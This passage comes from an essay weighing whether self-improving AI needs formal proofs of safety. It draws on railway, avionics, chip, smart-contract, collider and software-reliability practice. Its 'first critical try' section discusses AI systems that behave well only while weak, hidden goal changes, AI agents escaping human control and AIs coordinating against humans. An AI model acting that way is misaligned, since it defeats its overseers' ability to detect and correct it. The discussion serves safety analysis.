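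The recommendation is also vague. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, objected that "formal methods" covers hundreds of techniques, and listed 26 different tasks that engineers could already do with them. He wanted the standard to require a rigorous demonstration at every step of development, so that the design would provably meet the safety requirements, the source code would meet the design, and the machine code would meet the source code. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024), a supplement on mathematical techniques, similarly defines "assurance points", places in development where somebody could prove a property that links two documents or programs. But it says only that using some or all of them increases confidence, and adds that a full proof may be too complex, or take too many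 resources, to write out and check.

Of the four standards, only the Common Criteria require proofs, and only from developers who choose to aim for a high assurance level. Governments and customers use this international standard to evaluate products that must resist deliberate attack, such as smart cards and firewalls. It has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. For EAL7, the developer must write a formal model of the security policy, a formal specification of the product's functions and a formal high-level design, and must prove that they correspond. The developer must also show how the design maps to the code, but need not prove this formally. Evaluators still test the product and try to break into it. Very few products have reached EAL7, and a developer who can't produce the proofs can apply for a lower level.

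The fields also handle design faults differently. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, found "a surprising amount of disagreement" over the best ways to develop critical systems. Some engineers try to exclude design faults, by proof and other means. Others expect some faults to remain and try to survive them, for instance by having separate teams write versions of a program and putting the outputs to a vote. The nuclear industry uses separate protection systems, while security engineers put the critical functions into a small kernel. Anyone who appeals to safety-critical practice therefore has to specify whose practice they mean.

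### Mathematical proof and the burden of proof

A demand for proof can mean a demand for a theorem, or it can mean a burden of proof, as in a courtroom, where one side must make its case before anything happens. Regulators almost everywhere place a burden of proof on the builders of dangerous systems, but they very rarely require theorems.

Ladkin writes that industrial systems always have an independent assessor "who has to be convinced". The builder presents the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. On a railway project, a validator reviews the evidence and either agrees to the software's release or refuses it. Wiels, in *Formal Methods in Aerospace*, describes aircraft certification as a negotiation between the manufacturer and the authorities that lasts throughout development, with some terms settled separately for each aircraft.

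A theorem alone doesn't meet this burden. Ladkin imagines a builder who has a summer intern prove a design correct. She uses a good theorem prover and gets the result she wanted. But she may have written the requirements wrongly, or the builder may have given her inadequate ones. The design in the product may differ from the one she checked, and the compiler may be faulty. An assessor would need answers on all these points before relying on her theorem. Builders also regularly satisfy assessors without a theorem.

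A builder whose evidence falls short can gather more, change the design or accept restrictions on use. In rail, the validator may attach such restrictions to a recommendation. If the validator or the authority still isn't satisfied, the system stays out of service, even if the builder can't produce better evidence. Regulators treat unfamiliar methods in much the same way, and CENELEC rates machine learning "not recommended" for software architecture at SIL 1 to 4.

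For software, however, the burden is lighter than it sounds. IEC 61508 attaches a target failure rate to each safety function, but nobody has to show that the software meets the rate derived from that target, as Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) point out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. The builder instead shows that it used the recommended development methods. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which anyone adequately demonstrated the rate itself to an assessor. Ladkin adds that nobody has reliably shown that following such methods causes software to be good. Regulators thus put the burden on the builder but accept evidence about its development methods, partly because better evidence is so hard to obtain.

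Someone may think it hopeless to prove theorems about a self-improving AI and still hold that its developers must make a convincing case for its safety before they run it. Safety rules offer far more precedent for requiring such a case than for requiring a proof.

### Paris Métro line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since 1998. Its engineers used the B method, in which programmers write a program and its proof together, to develop the safety-critical control software on the trains and beside the track.

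Engineers begin with an abstract model that specifies what the software must do and which conditions must always hold, such as that no train receives permission to enter an occupied stretch of track. They then rewrite the model in increasing detail. For each rewriting, a tool generates "proof obligations", small theorems which together show that the detailed version still meets the requirements in the abstract one. The tool proves most of them automatically, and people guide it through the rest. The final version is simple enough for a program to translate into an ordinary programming language.

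For line 14, the engineers wrote over 110,000 lines of B and generated 86,000 lines of Ada from them. They still carried out functional validation, which checks whether the finished software does what the railway needs, and found no further bugs. The proofs covered only the B models, so the translation into Ada, the compiler and the computers on the trains needed other evidence, as did the assumption that the most abstract model described a safe railway.

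*Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, gives figures for the effort on other projects that used B. One project produced 158,000 lines of Ada and 43,610 proof obligations. People had to guide 3.3% of the proofs, or about 1,440, which took 4.6 person-months. On the Canarsie line in New York, where the on-board safety software alone was larger than all of line 14's, four people spent seven months expressing the requirements formally. Refining the models into code, guiding the proofs and functional testing took nine person-months each. So about half of the 55 person-months went into stating what the software should do, and only about a sixth into guiding proofs.

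The operator, RATP, had a strong safety motive for using proof because a driverless train has nobody in the cab to brake when the software misjudges a distance. Proof also saved rework. CLEARSY, which sells B tools, quotes an RATP manager in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) who said in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time". RATP chose proof even though a failure would leave plenty of people able to respond. A controller can stop a train, and engineers can then repair its software. Today's standard would also have accepted static analysis instead of proof.

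### Airbus's unit proofs

Airbus software engineers describe each function of a program, often only a few lines of code, in a "low-level requirement". Traditionally they wrote it in informal pseudo-code. An engineer then worked out test inputs and expected results by hand and ran the function on the type of computer used in the aircraft, and colleagues reviewed the tests. According to *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, Airbus has also used "unit proof" since 2002. The engineer writes the requirement as logical conditions on the function's inputs and outputs, and a tool tries to prove that the C code satisfies them. These proofs have replaced some unit tests for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport.

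*Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, describes a function from a real program that reports whether a data transfer between parts of the computer has finished. The function must read the hardware's status register exactly once. It must return the code for "busy" if the register's busy bit is set, the code for a transfer error if the busy bit is clear but the error bit is set, and the code for success otherwise. The tool proved the C code correct without human help. The proof covers every possible value of the register, but it assumes that the hardware sets the two bits correctly.

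When the tool proves a function that calls another, it replaces the called function with a simplified stand-in. Souyris and colleagues point out that unit proof therefore also misses errors in which the calling function is based on a misunderstanding of what the called function does. Airbus looks for these errors by testing the assembled program. It also tests timing, the interaction with hardware and the high-level requirements, which its engineers write in ordinary language.

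By 2018 Airbus was using a new process that made unit proofs optional on two medium-sized projects. Its engineers could prove about 90% of the code, and about 90% of the proofs ran automatically once somebody had supplied facts about the loops. They tested what they couldn't prove, such as assembly code and unusual C. Brahmi and colleagues thought that fully formal development was still not quite practical for most avionics software.

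The engineers say openly that the motive was cost. Verification made up about 70% of the cost of developing avionics software, and its share was growing. Airbus wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75% while keeping the software as safe as before. It had not reached that target, but the engineers were confident of saving 50%. They do not suggest that Airbus thought its earlier, tested software was too dangerous to fly.

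Airbus began using unit proof before any standard provided for it, so the company had to persuade the certification authorities to accept such proofs as an alternative to the tests in DO-178B.

### A test for each supposed reason

Advocates of proof for AI say three features make it necessary: irreversible failure, a required failure rate too low to confirm by testing, and attackers who search for flaws. If a feature explains why industries use proofs, proofs should be common where it is present and rare where it is absent. Cases where builders face the feature but rely on other methods, or use proofs without it, would count against that explanation.

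Where engineers proved nothing, they may have thought a proof unnecessary, or they may have wanted one and found it impossible. Only the first possibility suggests that the feature is a weak reason for proof. The second shows that the conditions for proof were missing, which is a different problem for advocates of proof. If the builders instead added a separate protection system or restricted the product's use, they took the danger seriously and addressed it in another way.

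Cases where builders used proof on a system without the feature that supposedly justifies it are easier to interpret, because the builders must have had another reason. That feature can still be a good reason for proof, just as fear of fire is a good reason to buy a smoke alarm even if some people buy one because their insurer insists.

Butler and Finelli argued in the 1990s that nobody can test software long enough to show extremely low failure rates, which gave every maker of Level A avionics software a reason to use proof. Yet in 2018, Brahmi and colleagues wrote that most avionics software processes still relied on informal specifications, reviews and hand-written tests. Proof was feasible for much of this code, as Airbus's 90% shows, so impossibility doesn't explain its absence. Where Airbus did adopt proof, it used proof in place of tests of individual functions but still tested the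 whole program, even though the low failure rate is required of the whole program.

### The cost explanation

A rival explanation is that firms prove things where proof is cheap relative to failure. Suppose that proving a component costs c_P, and that the tests and reviews it replaces cost c_T. Let p_P and p_T be the chances of a serious failure after proof and after testing, and L the loss that the firm would suffer. A firm that wants to minimise its expected costs chooses proof when

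c_P − c_T < (p_T − p_P) × L.

At Airbus, proof cost less than the tests it replaced, so it was worth using even if it made the software no safer. For chips, the loss a bug would cause matters more, and proof can be worth its cost even when nobody is in danger. MIRI puts the cost of the Pentium's division bug to Intel at $500 million. If proof cut the chance of another such bug by only two percentage points, Intel could spend $10 million more on it than on tests and still break even.

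Firms' own statements fit this account. *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012), a presentation by the American avionics maker Rockwell Collins, gives reducing cost as the first reason to use formal methods and increasing confidence as the second. At the French aircraft maker Dassault, engineers had been spending about a person-month on each new release of flight control software, checking by hand that abnormal inputs could not break the program's internal assumptions. Moy and Ledinot report that setting up an automatic proof of the same assumptions took roughly another person-month, after which each repetition needed little work. The proof would have saved no time on a single release. Because the program stays much the same from one version to the next, it would save about nine person-months over ten releases, unless a substantial change to the algorithms forced an expert to revise the analysis.

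The explanation risks fitting every case, since one can call any proof practical after somebody has done it and any missing proof impractical. But unlike the safety explanation, it predicts that proof should spread when tools improve, even if the danger stays the same. At Airbus, a flight software failure was no more deadly in 2018 than in 2002. Yet after its engineers had automated most of the work, Airbus went from scattered use of proof to planning the new process for all its new projects.

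Lecomte (2020) writes in *The Bourgeois Gentleman, Engineering and Formal Methods* that industrial uses of formal methods are still exceptions, and he reports the explanations he often hears. Some concern the effort involved, such as the difficulty of fitting the methods into an existing process. Others are lack of understanding, lack of training and the absence of any explicit market requirement. Some firms may therefore not use proof even where it would save them money, so their reliance on tests does not always reflect an expert judgement that tests are enough.

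If cost explains most of what industry does, then the existence of proved chips and train controllers is poor evidence that engineers consider proof indispensable when failure is catastrophic. AI developers may still need proof, because L in the formula is only the firm's own loss, and a company cannot lose more than it owns, however many people it harms. If L included the whole loss from a catastrophe caused by AI, it would be far larger, and a very expensive proof would be worth having even if it reduced the risk only slightly. The formula assumes, however, that a proof is available at some price.

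## Irreversible failure

Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a chip, which nobody can patch after sale. A self-improving AI may also be impossible to correct, but the obstacle is different. People call a failure irreversible for at least three reasons. A product may be unpatchable, as a chip is, although its maker can still replace it. A harm may be permanent, as a death is. Or people may lose control of a system because it resists correction or changes faster than they can respond.

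Irreversible harm and unfixable faults can occur separately. A fault in a pacemaker's software can kill the patient even if a doctor could have updated the software the next day. A pocket calculator with a faulty chip can't be patched, but it is almost harmless. Losing control of an AI may do no damage at first, but it leaves people unable to stop any damage the AI does later.

### The Pentium division bug

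Intel's 1993 Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers when dividing some pairs of numbers. It calculated each quotient in base 4, one digit at a time as in long division, looking up each digit (−2, −1, 0, 1 or 2) in a table. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reports that 16 entries were missing from the table, five of which could cause a wrong answer. It traces the fault to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition, not to a script that dropped five entries, as Intel had said. Checking the chip against the table its designers had defined would therefore not have exposed the fault.

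A proof about division itself would have exposed the missing table entries. Let r be the current remainder and d the divisor, both scaled so that the quotient still to be found is r/d. At each step the chip picks a digit q and computes a new remainder, 4r − qd. The remaining digits can contribute at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + …, which is 2/3, so the answer can be correct only if r stays between −2d/3 and 2d/3. The proof must show that whenever r is in that range, the table supplies a digit that keeps the new remainder there too. Suppose 4r is 2.6d. The correct digit, 2, leaves 0.6d, which is within the range. A missing entry gave 0 and left 2.6d, which later digits could not correct, so the proof would have failed at exactly those entries.

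Intel at first considered the bug "an extremely minor technical problem". After weeks of bad publicity, it agreed to replace everyone's faulty chips. Intel's 1994 annual report records a pretax charge of $475 million for replacements and write-offs, slightly less than the $500 million that MIRI gives. Sales of Pentium computers kept setting records during the crisis.

Chip makers then began proving arithmetic circuits and routines correct. In 1995, specialists working with Intel's rival AMD produced a machine-checked proof of the division routine for AMD's K5 processor. Intel proved the arithmetic correct in several later processors, and its engineers reported in 2009 that proof had largely replaced testing for the part of the Core i7 that carries out calculations. Division suits proof unusually well because the routine is small, its design is fixed before manufacture, and an international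 standard defines the right answer as the exact quotient, correctly rounded.

The Pentium could not be patched, but the harm was mostly financial and Intel never lost control of anything. The case therefore provides little evidence about what engineers do when a harm is permanent, and none about systems that resist correction.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold money and pay it out according to its code. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a verification tool, says that this code cannot be changed once deployed, so a defect remains exploitable. In mid-2025, financial services built from these contracts held about $140.7 billion.

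Developers can keep a way to change the code, however. Users send their requests to a "proxy" contract, which forwards them to a second contract containing the code, and the developers can later point the proxy at a replacement. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) found that upgradeable proxies made up only 3% of 44 million contracts. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) examined 32,186 proxies and found that only 583 had ever switched to new code. So developers often choose to make a contract unpatchable. Customers have an obvious reason to prefer this, since anyone who can replace the code could replace it with code that takes their money.

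Proof doesn't seem to be routine here, which suggests that being unpatchable isn't enough to make people demand it. *ESBMC* reports that only 20% of hacked protocols had been audited beforehand, and a team that skips an audit is unlikely to have paid for a proof. The audited protocols accounted for 10.8% of the losses. The survey treats this as a sign that checking before deployment protects users, but whether it is one depends on what share of all protocols, and of all the money in them, had been audited.

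Balancer, an exchange built from smart contracts, had done much more than most to secure its code, with over a dozen audit reports, a long-running reward scheme for people who found bugs, and formal proofs. On 3 November 2025, thieves still took about $128 million from its pools and from copies of its code, according to *Balancer* (2025), an article on Rekt, a site that covers cryptocurrency thefts.

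Each Balancer pool holds several kinds of token. A user can swap one kind for another at a price the pool calculates by formula, and depositors hold "pool tokens" that represent their share. When a user asked for a certain number of tokens, the code converted that number into common units and rounded the result down, so it charged for slightly less than the user received. According to a comment in the code, the effect was "expected to be minimal", and with ordinary amounts it was. At a conversion rate of 1.1, a request for 9,000,009 of the smallest units comes to 9,900,009.9, and rounding down understates it by less than one part in ten million. But a request for 9 units comes to 9.9, which rounds down to 9, an error of about 9%.

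The attack made the large error matter.

1. The attacker took pool tokens on credit, which Balancer allowed within a single transaction, and swapped them for almost everything in the pool. This left tiny balances.
2. The attacker then made dozens of tiny swaps, each slightly underpaid, which lowered the value that the pool calculated for itself.
3. Pool tokens were now cheap, so the attacker could buy enough to settle the debt and keep the difference.

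Certora, the company that had carried out the proofs, described their scope in *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025). In 2022 it had proved that users' balances of pool tokens never add up to more than the total supply, and that nobody can create pool tokens without adding assets to the pool. Neither theorem restricts the price of an individual swap. To make the proofs manageable, Certora had also replaced the pool's arithmetic with simplified functions, which can hide rounding errors. After the hack, it named two properties that would have exposed the flaw: swapping one token for another and back should never yield a gain, and no operation should reduce the value of a pool token. For Balancer's next version, Certora proved the first property, but only for simplified pools, because the full calculation was too complex for its tool.

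Testing had come closer to finding the fault that the thieves later used. *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, recounts that the firm found similar rounding faults in Balancer's code in 2021 with a program that generates test inputs automatically. The version the firm first reviewed did not yet contain the fault used in the theft.

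The losses were also less final than "unchangeable" suggests. FXStreet's *DeFi platforms face scrutiny after 120 million Balancer hack* (2025) reports that Balancer could freeze its newer pools but could not pause many older ones, because the period for doing so had ended. The operators of Berachain, one of the affected blockchains, stopped the whole chain and rolled it back. Rekt puts the money recovered or frozen at $38.4 million, about 30% of the total. People could not patch the contracts and could undo only part of the harm, but the contracts did not resist their efforts.

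### A test bomb and two colliders

People have made decisions without formal proofs even when those decisions risked permanent harm on the largest scale. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to start a fusion reaction that spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that this was very unlikely, but he could not call it impossible because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). The first test went ahead in July 1945.

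The best-known calculation came a year later, in a secret report by Teller and two colleagues. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. Lacking measurements of how often the nuclei would react, they made deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The losses still exceeded the gains, though by less at high temperatures. They excluded bombs much larger than those then under consideration from this conclusion, and asked for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental basis. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reactions with a purpose-built accelerator and found fusion less likely than Teller's group had assumed.

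A formal proof would not have settled the matter in 1945, even if the tools had existed, because a proof checker could have verified the arithmetic but not the physical formulas behind it. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who was asked by a physicist to check such a calculation. Hamming told him that the arithmetic seemed correct, but that he didn't know about the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen, since nobody could have done experiments at those energies. The physicist replied that he wanted Hamming to check the arithmetic, not the physics.

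Proof assistants already existed when physicists reviewed the safety of two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Critics feared that collisions might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert everything it touched. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* called the proposed mechanisms "firmly excluded" by established physics and concluded that there was no reason to delay RHIC.

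Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, based their case for the LHC's safety mainly on cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Since the Earth formed, more than 3 × 10^22 of them have struck it with at least as much energy as the LHC can produce. That is equivalent to about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes, and the Earth has survived. However, anything a cosmic ray creates would usually fly straight through the Earth, whereas a collider could create something slow enough to stay. The reviewers answered that electrically charged black holes would stop inside the Earth or the Sun anyway, and that neutral ones would stop inside very dense stars, which have also survived. They concluded that there was no basis for any conceivable threat.

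CERN, which runs the LHC, commissioned this review, and four of its five authors worked there, so it lacked the independent assessor that industrial safety rules usually require. But a theorem about the collider could not have replaced it, because the doubt was about the laws of nature. These cases show that people who fear permanent harm don't always demand formal proof, but not that AI developers can do without it. Nothing like a self-improving AI has occurred in nature, so developers have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence.

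### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the collider reviews to make a general point about very small risks. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance on the assumption that its argument contains no serious mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

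P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose P(X|A) is 10^-9, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and an unsound argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The last term is then 10^-3 × 10^-3, or one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so lowering the reported figure would barely reduce it. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists involved spoke of a chance below 10^-40 that the LHC would cause a black-hole disaster. With the same chances of a mistake, the total risk would still be one in a million.

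The chance of a serious mistake may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. An influential analysis of strangelets for RHIC had about 30 steps, so even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that something was wrong.

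That analysis did have a flaw. It relied on the survival of planets and stars, but if such disasters were common, only people on lucky planets would be left to study the question. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate put the risk below 10^-12 a year, lower than the original 2 × 10^-9. So an unsound argument can have a true conclusion, and in mathematics this appears to be common. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* cites an editor's remark that most new results in the papers he handled were true, although perhaps half the proofs were wrong. This is a reason to expect P(X|not A) to be well below 1 in many cases, but not to treat it as negligible when billions of lives are at stake.

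The formula can also set a standard. If a collider disaster would kill 6.5 billion people and society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, P(X) must be below about 1.5 × 10^-7. Even if only one safety argument in ten thousand were unsound, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought that nobody had justified such a figure, and that the LHC's safety report should not settle the question.

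Some readers objected that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. The paper replies that no known mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous and the risks cancel out. It recommends that other people repeat the calculations, and that analysts add independent arguments that would still hold if the main one failed. The best LHC analysis of black holes did the latter by arguing that they would evaporate, that any stable ones would keep an electric charge and so stop inside planets and stars, and that stable neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars.

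Ord and his colleagues also divide the ways an argument can fail into errors of theory, model and calculation. Suppose the theory has a 0.1% chance of being inadequate, and the model and the calculation each have a 1% chance of being wrong. If the three are independent, the argument has about a 2.1% chance of being unsound. A machine-checked proof that eliminated all calculation errors would reduce this only to about 1.1%, because checking the proof would not test the theory or the model.

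For AI, the most disputed quantity is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound. If a collider's safety argument fails, disaster is still unlikely, because it would require several strange things to be true at once. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligent AI to go wrong by default, so in their view a failed safety argument would probably be followed by catastrophe. If the argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, this adds a risk of one in 100,000 when P(X|not A) is one in a thousand, and one in 200 when it is 50%. People who agree on how likely a safety argument is to be sound can therefore disagree about whether it is good enough.

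### The first critical try

The argument for proof requires both a harm that nobody can undo and a reason to think that developers will not have learnt enough beforehand to prevent it. *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* restates Yudkowsky's claim that developers must get an AI's goals right the first time it is intelligent enough to kill everyone, because a failure would leave nobody alive to try again. They must also ensure that goals trained in safe conditions carry over to dangerous conditions.

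*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* sets out the usual reasoning. At some point developers will build an AI that could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, people's safety depends on what the AI chooses to do, because they can no longer count on it being unable to harm them. They may not know when they have reached that point, and still more powerful systems may follow.

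The essay also observes that having only one chance is not frightening in itself. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water has only one chance to find out whether it is deadly poison, but the risk is tiny. The first crewed Moon landing succeeded because engineers had practised in similar conditions where less was at stake. The disagreement is about whether developers can practise this way with AI. They may be unable to if an AI obstructs their attempts to learn its motives, for instance by behaving well only while it is weak.

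Developers can store the weights of earlier versions and return to them. This deals very well with the problem of an unpatchable product, because a neural network is a file and replacing it is much easier than recalling millions of chips. The self-editing coding agent that Zhang and colleagues built already keeps an archive of its predecessors. But an old copy cannot undo harm that a newer one has done, and it is useful only while people can still switch the newer one off. They must also notice the fault and know which copy predates it. If a change to the AI's goals stays hidden through many versions, they may restore a version that already has the change.

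To limit permanent harm, a developer can release a new system in stages, giving it to a few users with narrow permissions, watching what happens and widening access gradually, so that an early failure does less damage. This works for faults that appear at small scale. It offers little protection against a system that behaves well until it has enough power to act on harmful motives, because each stage gives it more power without revealing those motives. Limiting the customers also doesn't help if the system can already act inside the developer's own network.

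Slow progress helps against loss of control, at least where the danger is that an AI changes faster than people can respond. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* assumes that future systems will be largely scaled-up versions of present ones, so developers can test safety methods now and apply the lessons later. It also doubts that methods which show no sign of working on current models will work on later ones. Time also helps after something has gone wrong. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* imagines two AI agents that separately escape human control. People have a much better chance of dealing with the first before the second escapes if the escapes are six months apart rather than days apart. But slow progress does not help against a system that has become powerful enough to defeat any attempt to correct it.

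For that reason the essay recommends trying to prevent any single AI from gaining such power. Other AI systems, better defences and human institutions could together outweigh any one agent. This would avoid the simplest form of the first critical try, but it makes people depend on the other AIs. The first moment when those AIs could all coordinate against humans and succeed would itself be a critical try. Developers could try to stop them from communicating privately, although according to the essay this would be difficult with highly superintelligent agents.

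Others think people could be ready in advance. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* points out that the first critical try need not be the first attempt at a method, just as engineers need not build the same bridge a hundred times before they trust it. This comparison holds if the same principles govern weak and powerful AIs, as they do small and large bridges. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that developers might first create a trustworthy AI able to replace human researchers, which would then solve the harder problems. This would move the critical step to an earlier and weaker system, where mistakes may be easier to correct, but people must still be able to tell that this system deserves their trust.

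Proof has one advantage over practice at lower stakes, because a theorem that covers every input also covers those an AI will meet only once it is powerful. A test in safe conditions leaves open how the AI will behave in dangerous ones. But Balancer's theorems also covered every swap, including the thieves', and did not establish that the price was right. Certora found the missing properties by studying the theft, which nobody would be able to do after a failed first critical try.

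## Reliability that testing cannot show

Some systems must fail so rarely that testing cannot confirm they are reliable enough, and advocates of proof think a self-improving AI would be one. Designers of flight controls face the same problem, since they may have to keep the chance of failure to about one in a billion per flight hour, but most aircraft makers did not turn to proof.

The best-known statement of the problem is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, who had presented a shorter version at a conference in 1991. They use "ultrareliability" to mean a failure rate below one in ten million per hour.

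### A million years on test

Software does not wear out as machinery does. A faulty program fails only when an input triggers the fault. Nobody can predict when such an input will arrive, so failures in use look random. Let p be the chance that any one input causes a failure. After n inputs, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula that describes risk over many self-modifications.

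Butler and Finelli take a system that may have at most a 10^-9 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight.

1. If the failure rate is constant and the mean time to failure is μ hours, the chance of a failure within ten hours is 1 − e^(−10/μ).
2. For that chance to equal 10^-9, μ must be 10 / −ln(1 − 10^-9), which is about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years.
3. Somebody who tests one copy should therefore expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure. With ten copies running at once the wait is about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is 114 years.

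They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies. Even these figures are optimistic, because one failure is too few to estimate a rate with any confidence.

### What a clean record supports

A tester might run the system n times without seeing a failure. If each trial has a chance p of failure, the probability that all n succeed is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn), which is about 5% when pn is 3. A failure rate above 3/n would therefore produce n failure-free trials less than 5% of the time. So n failure-free trials support the claim that the rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence, but no lower figure. For example, after a thousand failure-free trials, the true rate could still be 0.3%.

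At 99% confidence the limit is about 4.6/n. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000), Bev Littlewood, a British specialist in software reliability, applies this to protection systems, which act only when something goes wrong. Littlewood writes that a system must handle about 4,600 demands to act without failing to support a failure rate of one in a thousand, and 46,000 to support one in ten thousand. Engineers ran a test of this kind on the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England.

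Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini published a similar result in 1993, the same year as Butler and Finelli's article. They showed that if every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test, a system that has run for t0 hours without failing has a t0/(t0 + t) chance of surviving t more hours, and so only a 50:50 chance of surviving another t0 hours. For the chance of failure in the next ten hours to be as low as 10^-9, t0 has to be about ten billion hours, as in Butler and Finelli's calculation. Someone who already had strong grounds for trusting the system would need a shorter test, but would then be relying mainly on those grounds.

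The 3/n rule also shows how much testing a series of self-modifications would need. To keep the total risk over N modifications below about 10%, the risk of each must be below 0.1/N, and a tester needs about 30N clean trials to support that. A billion modifications would need 30 billion trials. The self-editing coding agent that Zhang and colleagues built ran for 80 rounds, which would need 2,400. So the claim that tests cannot show the risk to be small enough is very strong for the AI that Yudkowsky imagined, but much weaker for a system that changes itself a few dozen times, provided that the trials resemble the real changes.

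### Removing bugs one at a time

Developers normally fix the bugs that tests reveal, so they might hope to extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which researchers measured a program's failure rate as they removed its bugs. The program failed on 98% of inputs after one bug was removed and on 0.08% after six were removed. In the trend Butler and Finelli fitted, each repair cut the failure rate by about three-quarters.

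A flight control program may read its inputs ten times a second, or 360,000 times in a ten-hour flight. To meet the 10^-9 requirement, it can fail on at most about 2.8 inputs in 10^15. If the trend continued, the program would reach this level after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would appear only about once in 10^14 inputs, so finding that bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

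Reliability is unlikely to keep improving at the same rate, because developers find the common faults first. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Once most of the common faults are fixed, each remaining one takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less.

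A repair can also introduce a new fault of any severity, and the program's earlier record cannot rule this out. Littlewood considers this a more serious objection than the time testing takes, at least for nuclear protection systems, whose reliability targets are modest enough that testing can sometimes show they have been met. He suggests treating a repaired program as new and counting only its failure-free running since the repair. Under this cautious rule, a system that keeps modifying itself never builds up a long record.

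### Programs that vote

Engineers protect against hardware breakdowns by installing several computers and using the majority output, and some do the same with separately written versions of a program. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million, and the system fails only when at least two fail on the same input. If the versions fail independently, the system fails with probability of about 3p², or 3 × 10^-12 per input. At one input a second, that is about 10^-8 failures per hour, well within the ultrareliable range. Testers can measure a failure rate of one in a million, so if the versions failed independently, feasible tests of each version could support a claim of an extremely low failure rate for the system.

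If the versions do not fail independently, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. For hardware, engineers can justify assuming independence by giving each computer its own power supply and shielding it from the others. But programming errors come from human reasoning, and separate teams can make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in the 1980s by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

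Similar mistakes are only part of the explanation. Littlewood points out that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of these and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand overall. If these failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on a tenth of a tenth of the hard inputs, or one in ten thousand of all inputs. This happens even if the teams never communicated and each version's failures on hard inputs are otherwise random.

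A long test cannot establish that versions of an extremely reliable program are independent, either, though an experiment can show that versions of a fairly unreliable one are not. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. A tester who ran them for a century would probably see no joint failure. If the tester then assumed independence, the calculated failure rate would be more than 300 times too low.

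Voting seems to make software more reliable, but it is hard to know by how much. The same problem affects any plan to have several AI models check one another, or to combine several imperfect safeguards, as some participants in the 2012 discussion of MIRI's work preferred. Models that have learnt from similar data may miss the same things, and a few thousand trials without a joint failure could not rule out a joint failure rate of one in a million.

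### Systems that act rarely

Testers can measure even ultrareliability if a system acts rarely and they can test it quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected testing time before one failure if each trial lasts a tenth of a second and the system is allowed a 10^-9 chance of failing in ten hours of service.

| How often the system acts | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| Ten times a second | 1.14 million years |
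| Once a second | 114,000 years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.32 years |
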